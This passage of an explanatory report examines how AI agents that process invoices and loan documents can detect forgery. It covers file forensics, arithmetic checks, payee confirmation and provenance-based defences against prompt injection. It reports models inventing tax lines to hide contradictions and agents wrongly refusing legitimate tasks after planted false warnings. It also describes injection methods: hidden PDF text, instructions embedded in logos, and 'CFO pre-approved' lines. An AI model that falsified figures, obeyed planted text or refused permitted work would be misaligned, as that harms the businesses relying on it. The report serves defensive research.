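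The weighted average is meant to reward agreement between modules, but it never determined the score in the tests, and it cannot do so for a file without suspicious active content. The five forensic modules have a combined weight of 1.00 out of 1.30, so the average for such a file is at most 77% of the highest module score, below the 90% it would have to exceed. Two strong clues therefore count no more than the stronger one alone. The developers acknowledge that the evidence could be combined in a better way.

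### What TrustPaper caught and missed

The developers tested 60 genuine certificates and 360 forged ones. They checked every file twice, once with the issuer's profile and once with generic rules that treated features such as any incremental update as suspicious.

| Files | Number | Flagged using the issuer's profile | Flagged using generic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Forged with no attempt to hide the editing | 120 | 120 | 120 |
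| Forged by someone who hid the traces in the metadata | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Forged by someone who knew the profile | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The generic rules gave every file a score of 49.5, so no threshold could separate forged files from genuine ones. With the profile, the program flagged all 300 files from the less informed forgers and none of the genuine files. But it gave the 60 forgeries by people who knew the profile a score of 0, the same as the genuine certificates.

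Both issuers were synthetic, because real certificates contain health data that the developers couldn't publish. All the files of one kind from one issuer got the same result, so the 300 detected forgeries amount to ten distinct cases, from five forgery methods and two issuers. These results are good evidence that a profile helps, but they don't show how often the program would wrongly flag a real certificate. The program labeled only 30 of the 300 "falsification" and the other 270 "suspicious", which means a person would have to review them.

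The retailer could build a similar profile from the joinery's past invoices if it was sure they were genuine. If the joinery updated its invoicing program, its new invoices might raise alerts until somebody approved a new profile. A stranger with the same invoicing program could fabricate an invoice with the right structure, and TrustPaper isn't designed to detect that kind of forgery.

The program also needs the issuer's identity to select a profile. The tests assumed that this information came from a trusted source. If the program takes the issuer's name from the document, the forger can influence which profile it selects.

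### Do the numbers agree?

Consistency checks look for contradictions in a file's content, regardless of how the file was made. The total on an invoice should equal the subtotal plus tax and fees, minus any discount. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives similar equations for bank statements, where each balance should follow from the previous one, and for payslips, where net pay should equal gross pay plus additions minus deductions.

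Suppose the joinery's €18,400 total consists of 40 doors at €375 each, €3,000 in tax and a €400 deposit on the delivery racks. If somebody raises only the total to €28,400, the check fails because the items no longer add up to it. The check doesn't detect a changed account number, since that leaves the amounts as they were.

Genuine documents also fail these checks. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues, 2025) applied arithmetic rules to two public collections of receipts. Even after a person had corrected the labels, 3.5% of the documents in one collection and 4.5% in the other broke at least one rule. The most common cause was software misreading commas and full stops in numbers, but some images were cropped or faded, and some receipts had sums that really were wrong. If the retailer's 1,000 genuine invoices failed equally often,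 they would cause 35 to 45 false alarms.

Errors occur even without OCR. *Reclassified to Conform* (2026) examined 2,826 annual reports that 200 companies had filed electronically with the US securities regulator. Where a report gave every part of a total, the parts added up 98.7% of the time. Across all totals, including those with missing parts, they added up 89.8% of the time after allowing for rounding. A program should therefore treat a missing number differently from a wrong one. Hemmer and colleagues skip a rule if any of its values is missing, and they allow a difference of 0.5% for rounding, which would be €92 on the joinery's invoice.

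An AI model can hide a contradiction in a document before a program checks for it. In *From Recognition to Reasoning*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) introduced a collection of 10,656 receipts and found that models, particularly Gemini 3 Pro, sometimes changed a price or invented a tax line to make the items match the total. An agent that did this with an altered invoice would pass consistent figures to the checking program. As a safeguard, Hemmer and colleagues accept a value only if it appears exactly in the OCR text.

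Check digits test a single number. In an international bank account number (IBAN), two digits depend on all the other characters. To check them, software moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1.

An IBAN's check digits are better at catching OCR errors, such as reading 4417 as 4477, than fraud. If somebody changed only the last four digits of the joinery's IBAN from 4417 to 9052, the check would fail, because the number that software divides by 97 would grow by 4,635,000,000, which isn't a multiple of 97. But a thief who wants to receive the money needs a real account, and its IBAN has correct check digits.

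Software can also compare identifiers that should match within one document or across several. This check would have exposed many of the forged loan files. However, Ren and colleagues point out that an honest applicant's documents may not match, because the applicant may have several accounts or a new address, and issuers hide different parts of an account number. They didn't measure how many false alarms this would cause. Matching identifiers also don't prove that a document is authentic.

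Some models, such as LogicLens, combine these checks with a search for visual flaws, looking for wrong sums and impossible dates as well as odd fonts and edges. Zeng, Miao and colleagues (2025) report in *LogicLens* that the model correctly classified 91.4% of the images in their own collection. Accuracy fell to 51.7% without its step-by-step reasoning, but that reasoning covers both visual and logical clues, so the result doesn't show how much the logic contributed.

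### Comparing the stored text with the page

The text stored in a PDF, called the text layer, should match the visible page. A program can check this by turning the page into an image, running OCR on it and comparing the result with the text layer. If somebody covers the number 4417 with a picture of 9052, the page shows 9052, but the text layer may still contain 4417. If the text layer also contains 9052, the comparison finds no difference.

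In *Multilayer Forensic Tampering Detection*, Millet, Valade and colleagues (2026) examined a falsified sick-leave certificate and found that the doctor's name in its text layer differed from the one shown on the page. Their program also found five inconsistent dates and signs that something covered the original page. The program combines evidence from metadata, structure, coverings, fonts and images into a weighted score, leaving out any type of evidence that the file has no material for.

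The falsified certificate scored 54%, which is high risk. An unmodified letter scored 33%, just three points below the high-risk range. Its score was that high mainly because it lacked an optional block of metadata that many legitimate programs never write. The paper gives results for only three files, including one with malicious code, which is too few to show how often the program is wrong. TrustPaper, which two of the same researchers worked on, has issuer profiles that could prevent this kind of false alarm.

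The same comparison can reveal hidden instructions to an AI agent. PhantomLint (Murray, 2025) first searches the stored text for phrases that resemble instructions to a model. It then runs OCR on that part of the page to check whether a person could read them. It found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that Murray collected for the test.

PhantomLint also flagged three of the 3,257 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference, and all three were false alarms caused by OCR errors. The conference's organisers had previously reported hidden instructions in accepted papers, so either the authors had removed them or PhantomLint missed them. The false-positive rate was low, at about 0.09%, partly because the program compares only the passages that its first step marks as suspicious. A program that compared every figure on every invoice would have many more chances to misread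 one. Speed could also be a problem, since PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, tested whether a file's structure helps to find hidden instructions, using 973 PDFs that contained them and 973 similar but harmless ones. A detector that used both structure and extracted text classified 95.9% of the files correctly, while models that used structure alone did poorly. The researchers generated all the files themselves and don't claim that the detector would do as well on real documents.

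### When the applicant sends a photograph

A photograph has none of the original PDF's metadata, fonts, revisions or stored text, so only checks on the visible content remain, and these now depend on OCR. A photograph of the joinery's altered invoice would limit the retailer's checks as follows:

| Check | Possible with a photograph? | Would it expose 9052? |
|---|---|---|
| Program, fonts and revisions | No | Only with the original PDF, and only if the edit left traces |
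| Text layer against page image | No | Only with the original PDF, and only if the two differ |
| Arithmetic | Yes | No |
| Check digits | Yes | Only if the new account number is invalid |
| Matching identifiers | Yes | Only if the old number also appears elsewhere |

It seems practical for a lender to require the original file when the issuer already provides a PDF. The genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms in the loan study were all PDFs that the account holder had downloaded from the issuers. Till receipts and paper invoices have no original file to ask for, and some customers may have only a printout. There seem to be no published trials showing how many honest applicants could meet such a requirement.

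A customer who sends a PDF may not be sending the original. Printing a bank statement from a web browser to a new PDF gives the file the browser's structure, which could look suspicious next to the bank's profile. Online compression tools also rewrite files, and Adhatarao and Lauradoux found that six of the 29 they tested left metadata naming a different program from the one that had apparently written the file. Instructions to customers would need to ask for the file they downloaded, not a copy made from it.

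The organisation also has to preserve the file after it arrives. If its upload page compresses PDFs or turns them into images, the page destroys the evidence before any program can examine it. And if the organisation still accepts photographs without further checks, a forger can avoid the file checks by sending a photograph.

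## Can the agent confirm the facts with the issuer instead?

A changed account number may leave no trace in a photograph, or even in the original file. The retailer can instead check with a source the sender doesn't control whether the joinery wants €18,400 paid to account 9052. This is called out-of-band confirmation because the answer comes through a different channel from the document. It can expose problems that no provenance check can, such as a dishonest employee putting a private account number on a genuine invoice.

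There is some indirect evidence that confirmation reduces fraud. UK losses from redirected invoices fell by 40% between 2020 and 2025, while banks were introducing checks on payees' names. Those checks probably helped, but nobody seems to have separated their effect from that of other measures.

### The telephone number on the invoice

A phone call doesn't confirm an invoice if the retailer's clerk takes the number from that invoice. Whoever changed 4417 to 9052 could also have changed the joinery's phone number, in which case the clerk would be calling the forger. FICO, which sells fraud-detection software, warns in a blog post, *Confirmation of Payee Might Not Stop Push Payment Fraud*, that payers whose bank advises them to contact the payee may well use the details on the invoice. Replying to the email may also reach the forger. UK Finance, the British banking trade association, says in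 its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that invoice fraud often involves intercepted emails or a compromised email account.

The clerk needs a number that the retailer had before the invoice arrived, such as the one in the original contract. The clerk also has to place the call, because an incoming call can be part of the fraud. Wu and colleagues cite a scheme against the Italian wealth manager Fideuram that combined executives' cloned voices with impersonated message threads. They recommend calling back about financial documents, but give no figures on how well this works.

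Calls also take time. At ten minutes each, confirming all 1,010 of the retailer's invoices would take 168 hours. If only 12 of them had a new account number, calling about those would take two hours.

### Orders and supplier records

The retailer already has some of the facts in its own records. Microsoft's Dynamics 365 Finance, accounting software for larger companies, can compare an invoice with the purchase order (a two-way match) or with both the order and the record of what arrived (a three-way match). If the retailer orders forty doors and the joinery delivers thirty but bills for forty, a three-way match finds the discrepancy and a two-way match does not.

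The agent needs to compare the bank account separately with the stored supplier record. If the retailer pays only the stored account, the forger has to get the record changed. UK Finance describes criminals who pose as a supplier and claim that its bank details have changed, so a request to change them is a good reason to call the known number.

This method works only when the relying party has something to compare the document with. An insurer has no purchase order for a customer's car repair, and a company dealing with a new supplier has no stored record of it.

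### Does the account belong to the joinery?

Banks can check whether a name and an account number belong together. The UK introduced its service, Confirmation of Payee, in 2020, and similar checks have been mandatory in the euro area since October 2025. A check works like this:

1. The retailer enters the payee's name and account number.
2. The retailer's bank sends them to the bank that holds the account.
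3. That bank compares the name with the account holder's name.
4. The retailer sees the result before authorising the payment.

In the UK, the result is a match, a close match, no match or "unavailable", as Eftsure's *5 years in* explains. The result depends on the name that the retailer's software sends as well as on the account:

| Account | Name the retailer sends | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
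| 9052, in the thief's or employee's own name | The joinery's | No match |
| 9052, held by a company with a very similar name | The joinery's | Close match, or even a match |
| 9052, in the thief's name | The thief's, copied from an altered invoice | Match |
| 4417, the joinery's real account | A trading name the bank doesn't have | No match or close match |

An agent that copies both the name and the account number from the page could get a match for a fraudulent payment. It should take the name from the supplier record. EU rules also allow a check against a company's tax number or similar identifier, if the payee's bank supports this. But companies may opt out of the check when they submit payments in batches, and many accounts departments pay suppliers this way.

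False alarms are common, at least for consumers. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Empfängerüberprüfung beim Banking*, a news agency report from October 2026, describes a German survey of people who had received at least one warning in the previous six months. Of these, 58% got warnings on at least about a quarter of their transfers. Germany's consumer federation blames banks for comparing names character by character, so a missing middle name or misplaced hyphen triggers a warning. Some people said they now ignored the warnings, although payers who do so bear the full loss if the payment goes wrong. Others said the check had caught outdated bank details or mistakes from photographing an invoice, and an agent could make such mistakes too.

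Coverage is good within some countries. Pay.UK's *Shaping payments in Australia* (2025) puts the British service's coverage at more than 99% of transfers through Faster Payments, the UK's main instant payment system. *Pay.UK publishes 2025 Annual Report* reports more than 2.7 million checks a day by the end of 2025, when Faster Payments handled about 15 million transfers a day. Most of the transfers without a check probably went to payees the customer had already saved. A redirected invoice normally involves a new account, so it should trigger a check.

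Other countries are further behind. Australia began introducing the service in July 2025, and Bulgarian banks planned to phase theirs in from 1 December 2026, according to СЕГА's *Банките ще правят по-строги проверки при преводите* (2026). The US Federal Reserve introduced a name-checking tool for financial institutions in January 2026. PYMNTS's *Europe's Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026) notes that checks on cross-border payments still depend on systems built country by country.

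### Has fraud fallen?

UK Finance counts invoice and mandate scams, in which a criminal redirects a payment meant for a genuine payee:

| | 2020 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, personal accounts | 2,903 | 1,088 | −63% |
| Cases, business accounts | 1,818 | 1,217 | −33% |
| Losses, personal accounts | £25.1m | £13.3m | −47% |
| Losses, business accounts | £43.6m | £28.0m | −36% |

Losses from all scams in which victims authorised the payment rose by 37% over the same period, so the fall in invoice fraud wasn't part of a general decline. Businesses benefited less than individuals. The average business case in 2025 still cost about £23,000, and businesses got back only 38% of what they lost.

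Pay.UK, which runs Confirmation of Payee, reports that claims about payments to the wrong account have fallen by 59% as a share of Faster Payments since the check launched. It also reports that losses from some types of fraud fell by 20% to 40%, but doesn't name the types. The 59% figure is good evidence that the check catches mistakes, which was its original purpose. It is weaker evidence about fraud, because a thief can respond to the check by opening an account in a similar name.

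Banks also strengthened other controls in those years, and since October 2024 they have had to reimburse many scam victims. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK payments regulator commissioned, found that monthly scam losses through Faster Payments were about 21% lower after the reimbursement rule took effect than in 2023. It attributed at least part of the fall to the rule but did not assess payee checks.

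The rule can't explain most of the fall in invoice fraud, because total invoice losses had already dropped from £68.8 million in 2020 to £50.3 million in 2023. It also protects only individuals, very small businesses and charities, so it gives banks less reason to protect a larger retailer's payments.

Redirected payments still cause large losses elsewhere. IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, lists $3 billion in 2025 losses from business email compromise, a broader category that includes invoice fraud.

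### Income records and public registers

A lender can get an applicant's account data from the bank instead of judging whether a bank statement is genuine. Under Europe's open banking rules, the applicant logs in to their bank and agrees to share account data with a licensed company, which retrieves the balance and transactions. In the United States, lenders can pay the tax authority's Income Verification Express Service for transcripts of an applicant's tax returns if the applicant consents. The Work Number, an Equifax service, supplies pay records that it collects from employers.

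The forged files in the loan study by Ren and colleagues would have mattered much less if the lender had relied on data from these sources instead of the PDFs. But an applicant can refuse consent or share only one of several accounts. Payroll databases cover only participating employers, and a tax transcript may be months behind the applicant's current income.

A register lets the relying party look up a particular document. France's tax authority has a website where a landlord or lender enters the taxpayer number and reference number from a tax notice and sees the details on record. If somebody has raised the income on a genuine notice, it won't match the income on record. A register that confirmed only that the reference number existed would catch many fabricated notices but not the altered one.

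Poland has a register of VAT-registered businesses and their bank accounts. If the joinery were Polish, the retailer could settle the case by looking up the joinery's tax number and checking whether 9052 was listed. Buyers have a reason to check, because they risk losing a tax deduction if they pay a large invoice to an unlisted account.

### Structured invoices and Peppol

A structured electronic invoice is a file of labelled data, so software can read the account number without OCR. The European standard EN 16931 defines the main fields and what they mean. It also sets rules, for example that the total with VAT must equal the total without VAT plus the VAT. The standard doesn't cover where an invoice came from, so one from a stranger can still follow all of these rules.

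Peppol, an international network for exchanging business documents, provides some evidence of origin. If the joinery and the retailer both use it, an invoice goes through these steps:

1. The joinery's software gives the invoice to an access point, a service provider connected to the network.
2. The access point looks up the retailer's identifier to find the retailer's own access point.
3. It signs and encrypts the message and sends it there.
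4. The retailer's access point checks the signature and delivers the invoice.

The signature shows which access point sent the message and that nobody changed it between the two providers. The joinery doesn't sign the message itself, so the retailer depends on the joinery's provider to have checked its customer's identity. Peppol also doesn't check who owns the bank account on the invoice. A thief with the login to the joinery's invoicing program could send an invoice with 9052 through the network.

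Peppol does prevent the original fraud, in which somebody intercepted an emailed PDF, as long as the retailer stops accepting PDFs from the joinery. Otherwise, the forger can still email one.

Many suppliers no longer have a choice. In France, an ordinary PDF attached to an email doesn't meet the new requirements, as Salvador (2026), in *France moves business invoicing beyond the emailed PDF*, explains. BRF's *89 Prozent der belgischen Unternehmen bei Peppol registriert* gives the finance ministry's figure for Belgian companies that have joined Peppol. Luxembourg will require businesses to use the network from 2028, according to Paperjam's *La facture électronique, ce sera (bientôt) automatique*. The main rules for invoices between businesses in six countries are:

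| Country | In force by December 2026 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Nearly all businesses use the tax authority's platform, most of them since 2019 | — |
| Germany | Businesses must be able to receive structured invoices, since January 2025 | Duty to issue them, in stages from 2027 |
| Belgium | Structured invoices mandatory since January 2026 | — |
| Poland | Large companies since February 2026 and most others since April | The smallest sellers, from 2027 |
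| France | Businesses must be able to receive them, and large and mid-sized companies must issue them, since September 2026 | Smaller companies must issue them from September 2027 |
| Luxembourg | No general duty between businesses | Peppol invoices from 2028 |

These laws mainly serve tax collection. There seem to be no published measurements of their effect on redirected payments.

### Verifiable credentials

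A verifiable credential is a set of facts that an issuer has signed and the holder can show to others. It lets a relying party confirm a fact without contacting the issuer each time. Suppose the joinery's bank issued one with the firm's name, registration number and account number:

1. The bank signs the facts, along with a public key that belongs to the joinery's wallet, an app that stores credentials.
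2. The retailer asks for the firm's name and account number, and sends a random number with the request.
3. The joinery approves, and its wallet sends those facts with the bank's signature. It also signs the random number with its own secret key.
4. The retailer's software checks both signatures and the expiry date.
5. It looks up the credential's status in a published list, in case the bank has withdrawn it.

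The random number stops anyone from reusing an old presentation, and a thief who copies the credential can't sign the new number without the wallet's key, but neither protection applies to a photocopied barcode.

The joinery can hide its other details because the bank signs a list of hashes, each made from one fact and a random string. To reveal the account number, the wallet sends that number and its string. The retailer hashes the two together and looks for the result in the signed list. Without the random strings, the retailer could work out a hidden date of birth by hashing every possible date.

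The retailer still has to decide whether the issuer is a good source for the fact. The same is true of a signed bank-detail slip, where the bank's signature is better evidence about the account than the joinery's would be.

### The European wallet in December 2026

The EU is introducing this technology through the European Digital Identity Wallet, a mobile app for identity and official documents. Every member state was due to offer one by 24 December 2026, but Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in mid-September that only three of the 27 had done so. *Europe's digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (Liang, 2026) reported that Romania launched its ROWallet earlier that month.

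On 2 December, a senior Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The European Commission was still developing the certification requirements, which may explain why this assessment was gloomier than Euronews' count. Latvia expects to launch its own wallet in the first half of 2027.

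Even then, the wallet may help a lender sooner than it helps the retailer. The documents planned for Latvia's wallet include identity cards, driving licences and education records, and the official said the wallet would not be related to money. Using it will be optional, so a lender will need another way to check applicants who don't have one. The Commission proposed a separate wallet for businesses in November 2025.

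### When the source is wrong

A thief who controls the joinery's email and invoicing accounts can send a convincing request to change its bank details and a matching invoice. A call to the known number should expose this, unless the person who answers is the dishonest employee. A payee check doesn't depend on anyone at the joinery, so it is useful even after a call. If someone inside the retailer has changed the stored account number to 9052, comparing the invoice with the record won't reveal the change, but a payee check might.

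Official records can also contain false information that someone supplied earlier. Flanders subsidizes solar panel owners through green certificates. The Brussels Times' *€170 million in green certificate fraud discovered* (2026) reports that the main fraud involved false dates on invoices and inspection reports, which made installations look older and could qualify their owners for higher subsidies. After checks, the network operator suspended €172 million in payments between 2018 and 2025, but more than €62 million had already gone to applicants. If asked, the issuer could have confirmed that one of those certificates was genuine, even though it was based on a false date.

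## What should an agent do with the result of a check before it acts?

A check helps the retailer only if its result can stop a payment. Published research supports using ordinary software to check the original file before a model reads it and to decide whether a payment goes out. In tests, such designs have brought successful prompt injections close to zero, but a defence against planted instructions doesn't necessarily stop an altered account number. Nobody seems to have published a trial of provenance checks in a working document agent.

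### Why software should check the original file first

The retailer has to run its signature, manifest and file-structure checks on the joinery's original PDF, because converting the file discards the evidence those checks need. Conversion can also change the content. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) examines PDFs whose extracted text differs from the page a person inspected. Thienpreecha and Subramanian note that manipulated fonts can have the same effect, and they attribute the problem to the software that prepares files for the model.

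Some published designs start with extraction anyway. *Agent Gym* (2026) describes an invoice agent with nine stages. The agent classifies the document, has a language model extract the data, and then runs four rounds of validation, including a checksum on the tax number and a check of the calculations. The paper doesn't describe any of the nine stages as a signature or provenance check. The joinery's altered invoice has the right tax number and correct sums, so it would pass both tests.

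The model also shouldn't decide whether a signature is valid. A signature check has a definite result, whereas a model gives a likely answer that text in the invoice can influence. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model drafts a plan, and separate software verifies signatures and decides which tool calls to release. A manipulated model can still propose a bad payment, but it can't send one that the software hasn't authorised.

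The result of a check needs similar protection on its way to the payment step. Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Defense*, built a system that keeps such records out of the agent's reach. It sits between the agent and its tools, and works like this:

1. When a tool returns some text, the system records where the text came from and signs the record with a secret key.
2. It gives the agent a reference to the record, which the agent can't edit.
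3. When the agent asks for a sensitive action, such as a payment, the system looks up its own records of everything that has entered the agent's session.
4. It blocks the action if any of that material is untrusted, unless somebody with authority has cleared it.

The researchers also simulated a compromised agent that presented a genuine "trusted" label from unrelated data. A simpler verifier that relied on the label allowed the action, while the system that consulted its own records blocked it. The same could happen to the retailer if its agent presented the "valid" result from last month's invoice with this month's altered file. The payment step therefore has to check which file a result belongs to.

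### What does each result justify?

No published guidance seems to cover what an agent should do with every possible result. Existing standards and products address only part of this, mostly with a label or colour for a person to interpret.

| Result | What existing software or guidance does | What it means for the joinery's invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, trusted signer | Adobe's viewers show green, and C2PA calls the file "trusted" | The retailer still has to check that the signer is the joinery, and compare the account number with its records |
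| Valid, unknown signer | Adobe's viewers show yellow, and C2PA calls the file "valid" | A stranger may have signed it |
| Invalid | Adobe's viewers show red, and C2PA advises caution | The retailer shouldn't pay from this copy, but the joinery may have sent a good one |
| Absent | C2PA advises caution | This counts against the invoice only if the joinery normally signs |
| Contradictory | Nemecek and colleagues knew of no working system that compared a manifest with a watermark | Something needs a closer look, but the conflict doesn't show which evidence is wrong |

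The most important contradiction for the retailer would be between a valid signature and the retailer's own records. Suppose the joinery's signature is valid, but the invoice lists bank account 9052 and the supplier record lists 4417. The joinery may have changed banks, an employee may have changed the template, or a thief may be using the joinery's signing account. Examining the file further can't show which of these happened, so the retailer has to confirm the bank account through another channel.

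Responding too strictly to an "invalid" result can also cause harm. Anyone who can alter the PDF in transit can break its signature. If the retailer then rejects the bill altogether, the joinery goes unpaid even though the attacker hasn't forged anything useful. The retailer would limit the harm to a delay by asking the joinery for another copy, using contact details already on file.

### An authentic invoice can't give orders

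Prompt injection works because a model receives the retailer's instructions and the supplier's text in one stream and has to work out from the wording which parts to obey. *OWASP FinBot Lab* (Oakley and Modalavalasa, 2026) describes a training workshop scenario, not a documented loss, in which an agent approves a $50,000 invoice because its description includes the words "CFO pre-approved".

Images can contain instructions too. Yocam and colleagues hid some in an ordinary-looking company logo of the kind people put in email signatures. The instructions became readable text only when one of the agent's tools extracted them, so programs that scan an email's text for suspicious phrases could not find them before then.

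A valid signature on the invoice would show that the joinery sent the line about skipping approval, but it wouldn't make the instruction legitimate, because the joinery has no say over the retailer's approval rules. A sensible clerk who read "CFO pre-approved" on a bill would ask the CFO.

Weng and colleagues built a system that makes this separation explicit. An organisation's staff sign a series of instructions in advance, and the software releases them one at a time. A tool call goes ahead only if it fits the instruction currently released. The researchers report that this reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero, with "acceptable" performance on ordinary work. These signatures protect the organisation's orders to its agent. The system would need a separate check for the joinery's signature, which is evidence about the invoice and gives the joinery no authority over the agent.

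Models have also become better at ignoring planted instructions. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported that none of the attacks in 129 browser scenarios succeeded against Claude Opus 5. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. But a forger can send the same retailer many invoices, and neither figure measures how the model handles invoices in an accounts department.

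### How well do source labels work?

Several research groups label text by where it came from, so that the defence doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Yocam and colleagues tested their labelling system on 24 hidden instructions, all of which succeeded against an unprotected agent. Their system stopped all 24. A simpler labelling system did too, as long as every part of the agent ran within one trusted environment. A keyword scanner and a slightly more elaborate pattern-matching program each let through 15 (62.5%), because rewording or encoding an instruction often got past them.

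Twenty-four attacks are too few to establish a low failure rate. The design is a better reason for confidence than the number of attacks, because it blocks an action without reading the words. The protection covers only material that passes through the system, so it doesn't cover an instruction that an agent relays by another route.

This approach would be severe for invoices, because the researchers count OCR among the tools whose output is untrusted. An agent that had read a scanned invoice could not pay any bill in that session until somebody cleared the scan. In the researchers' tests, the agent completed 67% of legitimate tasks before they added an audited way to clear material, and 100% afterwards. The retailer would still need to decide what evidence is enough to clear an invoice.

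Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, put the labels inside the model. Each token (a word or part of a word) gets one of four labels, for the operator's instructions, the model's own earlier output, the user's input or untrusted outside content. When a language model produces a word, it calculates a score for each earlier token and converts the scores into weights, which determine how much each token influences the result. The new design adds a bias to the score that depends on the two labels:

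score = ordinary attention score + bias for this pair of labels

The bias for untrusted tokens starts as a large negative number. Weights depend exponentially on scores, so a bias of −5 would give an untrusted token about 1/148 of the weight of a trusted token with the same ordinary score.

Attacks on an undefended version of Meta's Llama-3-8B, a small open model, succeeded between 17% and 33% of the time across four sets of tests. With the labels and their accompanying training, attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on all four. Much of the improvement came from the training, since attacks on a version with similar training but no labels succeeded between 0.3% and 8.6% of the time. The labels made the most difference on kinds of attack that the model hadn't seen in training.

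This would be hard to apply to the joinery's invoice. In the training data and one of the four test sets, the planted words were labelled untrusted and the document around them had an ordinary label. The retailer's software couldn't identify the planted line in an invoice. It could label the whole invoice untrusted, but then the model might also give too little weight to the total and the order number. If it labelled the whole invoice as ordinary input, the planted line would have the same label as everything else.

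*Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi, 2025) combines source labels with programs that look for and remove suspicious text and image areas. The paper reports detecting 94% of injections, compared with 52% for keyword filtering. Even if the 94% rate held for invoices, about six of every 100 planted instructions would go undetected.

### Why 9052 may still get through

The altered account number on the joinery's invoice is data rather than an instruction, and it appears where the retailer expects an account number, so a program that looks for instructions has nothing to flag.

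*Agent-Sentry* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to read a file and pay the electricity bill in it. The amount, €156.90, and the account number both come from the file. The defence allows the payment because the file contains only a plain bill, the payment matches it, and the user asked the agent to pay what the file described. That is the right decision about prompt injection, but the same reasoning would presumably also allow the payment if somebody had changed the account number in the bill beforehand.

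*APEX* (2026) handles a similar case more strictly. The user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The notice announces an increase of €100, and an attacker has added text telling the agent to send a recurring payment to a different account. The system first works out from the user's request where each part of the payment may come from:

1. It finds the existing rent payment among the user's scheduled transactions and takes the payee from there.
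2. It lets the agent read the increase, €100, from the notice.
3. It adds that to the current rent and checks that the agent's proposed total, €1,200, is exactly the same.
4. It refuses the change of payee, because the user's request gives the notice no role in choosing one.

If the retailer's payments followed the same rule, the invoice could supply the amount, but the account number would have to come from the supplier record. The agent then couldn't pay account 9052, whether the number came from a planted instruction or simple tampering. The rule doesn't help with a new supplier's first invoice, because the retailer has no earlier payment or record. Microsoft's invoice agent blocks a new supplier until a person releases the record.

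The agent's tools have to be trustworthy too. Microsoft (2026) describes an agent that helps a finance team with supplier invoices. In this example, the attack comes through the description of one of the agent's tools, so checking every document wouldn't have prevented it.

### When a false warning stops a genuine payment

An attacker may want the agent to do nothing. For example, somebody could take the joinery's genuine invoice and add a false notice that a regulator has frozen the payment. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) tests how agents respond to false warnings of this kind.

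The study used 51 tasks in about 21 simulated workplaces. Each task had a clean version and a version where unverified text contained a false warning but the official records showed no problem. Xiao counted how often an agent completed the clean version but wrongly held back on the other. With ordinary instructions, this happened in 21.6% of tasks for DeepSeek-v4-pro, 27.5% for GPT-5.4 and 9.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

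Telling the agents to be cautious made this much worse, raising the rates to 64.7%, 41.2% and 86.3%. Gemini completed 96% of the clean tasks under both sets of instructions, so a company that tested it only on those tasks would have missed the problem.

Xiao then gave the agents labels showing how trustworthy each source was and a rule to verify a warning before holding back. An agent should look for support for the warning in an official record or in the document's content, and go ahead if it finds none. The table shows how many tasks with false warnings the agents completed in two of the simulated workplaces.

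| Tasks and instructions | DeepSeek-v4-pro | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 document-analysis tasks, ordinary | 80% | 67% | 100% |
| The same, cautious | 27% | 33% | 13% |
| The same, labels and verification rule | 100% | 73% | 100% |
| 16 publishing tasks, ordinary | 69% | 50% | 81% |
| The same, cautious | 19% | 31% | 38% |
| The same, labels and verification rule | 75% | 38% | 75% |

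In document analysis, the labels and the rule restored most of the work lost under the cautious instructions. But they replaced those instructions rather than adding to them, so part of the recovery may come from no longer telling the agents to stop at any sign of risk. The gains over ordinary instructions are much smaller, and in publishing two of the three models did slightly worse. The study also didn't test the labels without the rule, so it can't show which of them helped.

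Forged labels had little effect in document analysis, apparently because the agents compared the warning with the official record. In publishing, Gemini's wrongful refusals rose from 25% to 38% when the false warning carried a forged label, a difference of two tasks. When the attacker could also change the official record, the agents nearly always held back in document analysis. This was correct given the altered record, and it shows how much the method depends on that record. A retailer with an incorrect supplier list would have the same problem.

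The labels also didn't reliably protect confidential material. In seven publishing tasks where the agent should have kept personal data private, adding the labels raised GPT-5.4's leaks from two to three, while DeepSeek's fell from three to two and Gemini's from four to one. These numbers are small, but they don't show that an agent that has learned to discount unverified warnings will still respond properly to real ones.

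The wording of a warning also affected whether agents stopped. In seven document-analysis tasks, the agent should have stopped because of a genuine legal hold. DeepSeek stopped every time when the notice used emphatic warnings, and never when it stated the same facts plainly. The pattern was weaker for the other two models and didn't consistently recur in publishing tasks. If invoice agents behave similarly, a real but inconspicuous sign of fraud, such as an unfamiliar account number, could influence them less than an emphatic false warning.

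Most of the tests ran each task only once, and GPT-5.4 judged many of the results, including its own. Xiao also supplied the source labels directly, without a way to authenticate them. On a real invoice, the signature and confirmation checks are meant to authenticate the source. If somebody added the false notice after the joinery signed the PDF, a correct signature check would reveal it.

In 12 more tasks, the false warning never reached the agent because the software passed on only certain fields and dropped the free text. A structured electronic invoice might offer similar protection if the retailer's software ignored any field for notes, though that would also drop genuine messages from suppliers.

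### Products and guidance for this step

In May 2026 Digimarc, a company best known for digital watermarks, announced tools that let agents add signed provenance records to files, verify incoming records and keep a log, according to Help Net Security's *Digimarc adds provenance, audit, and verification controls for AI agent workflows*. The tools build on C2PA and work through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to other software. They were then available to a small group of early partners.

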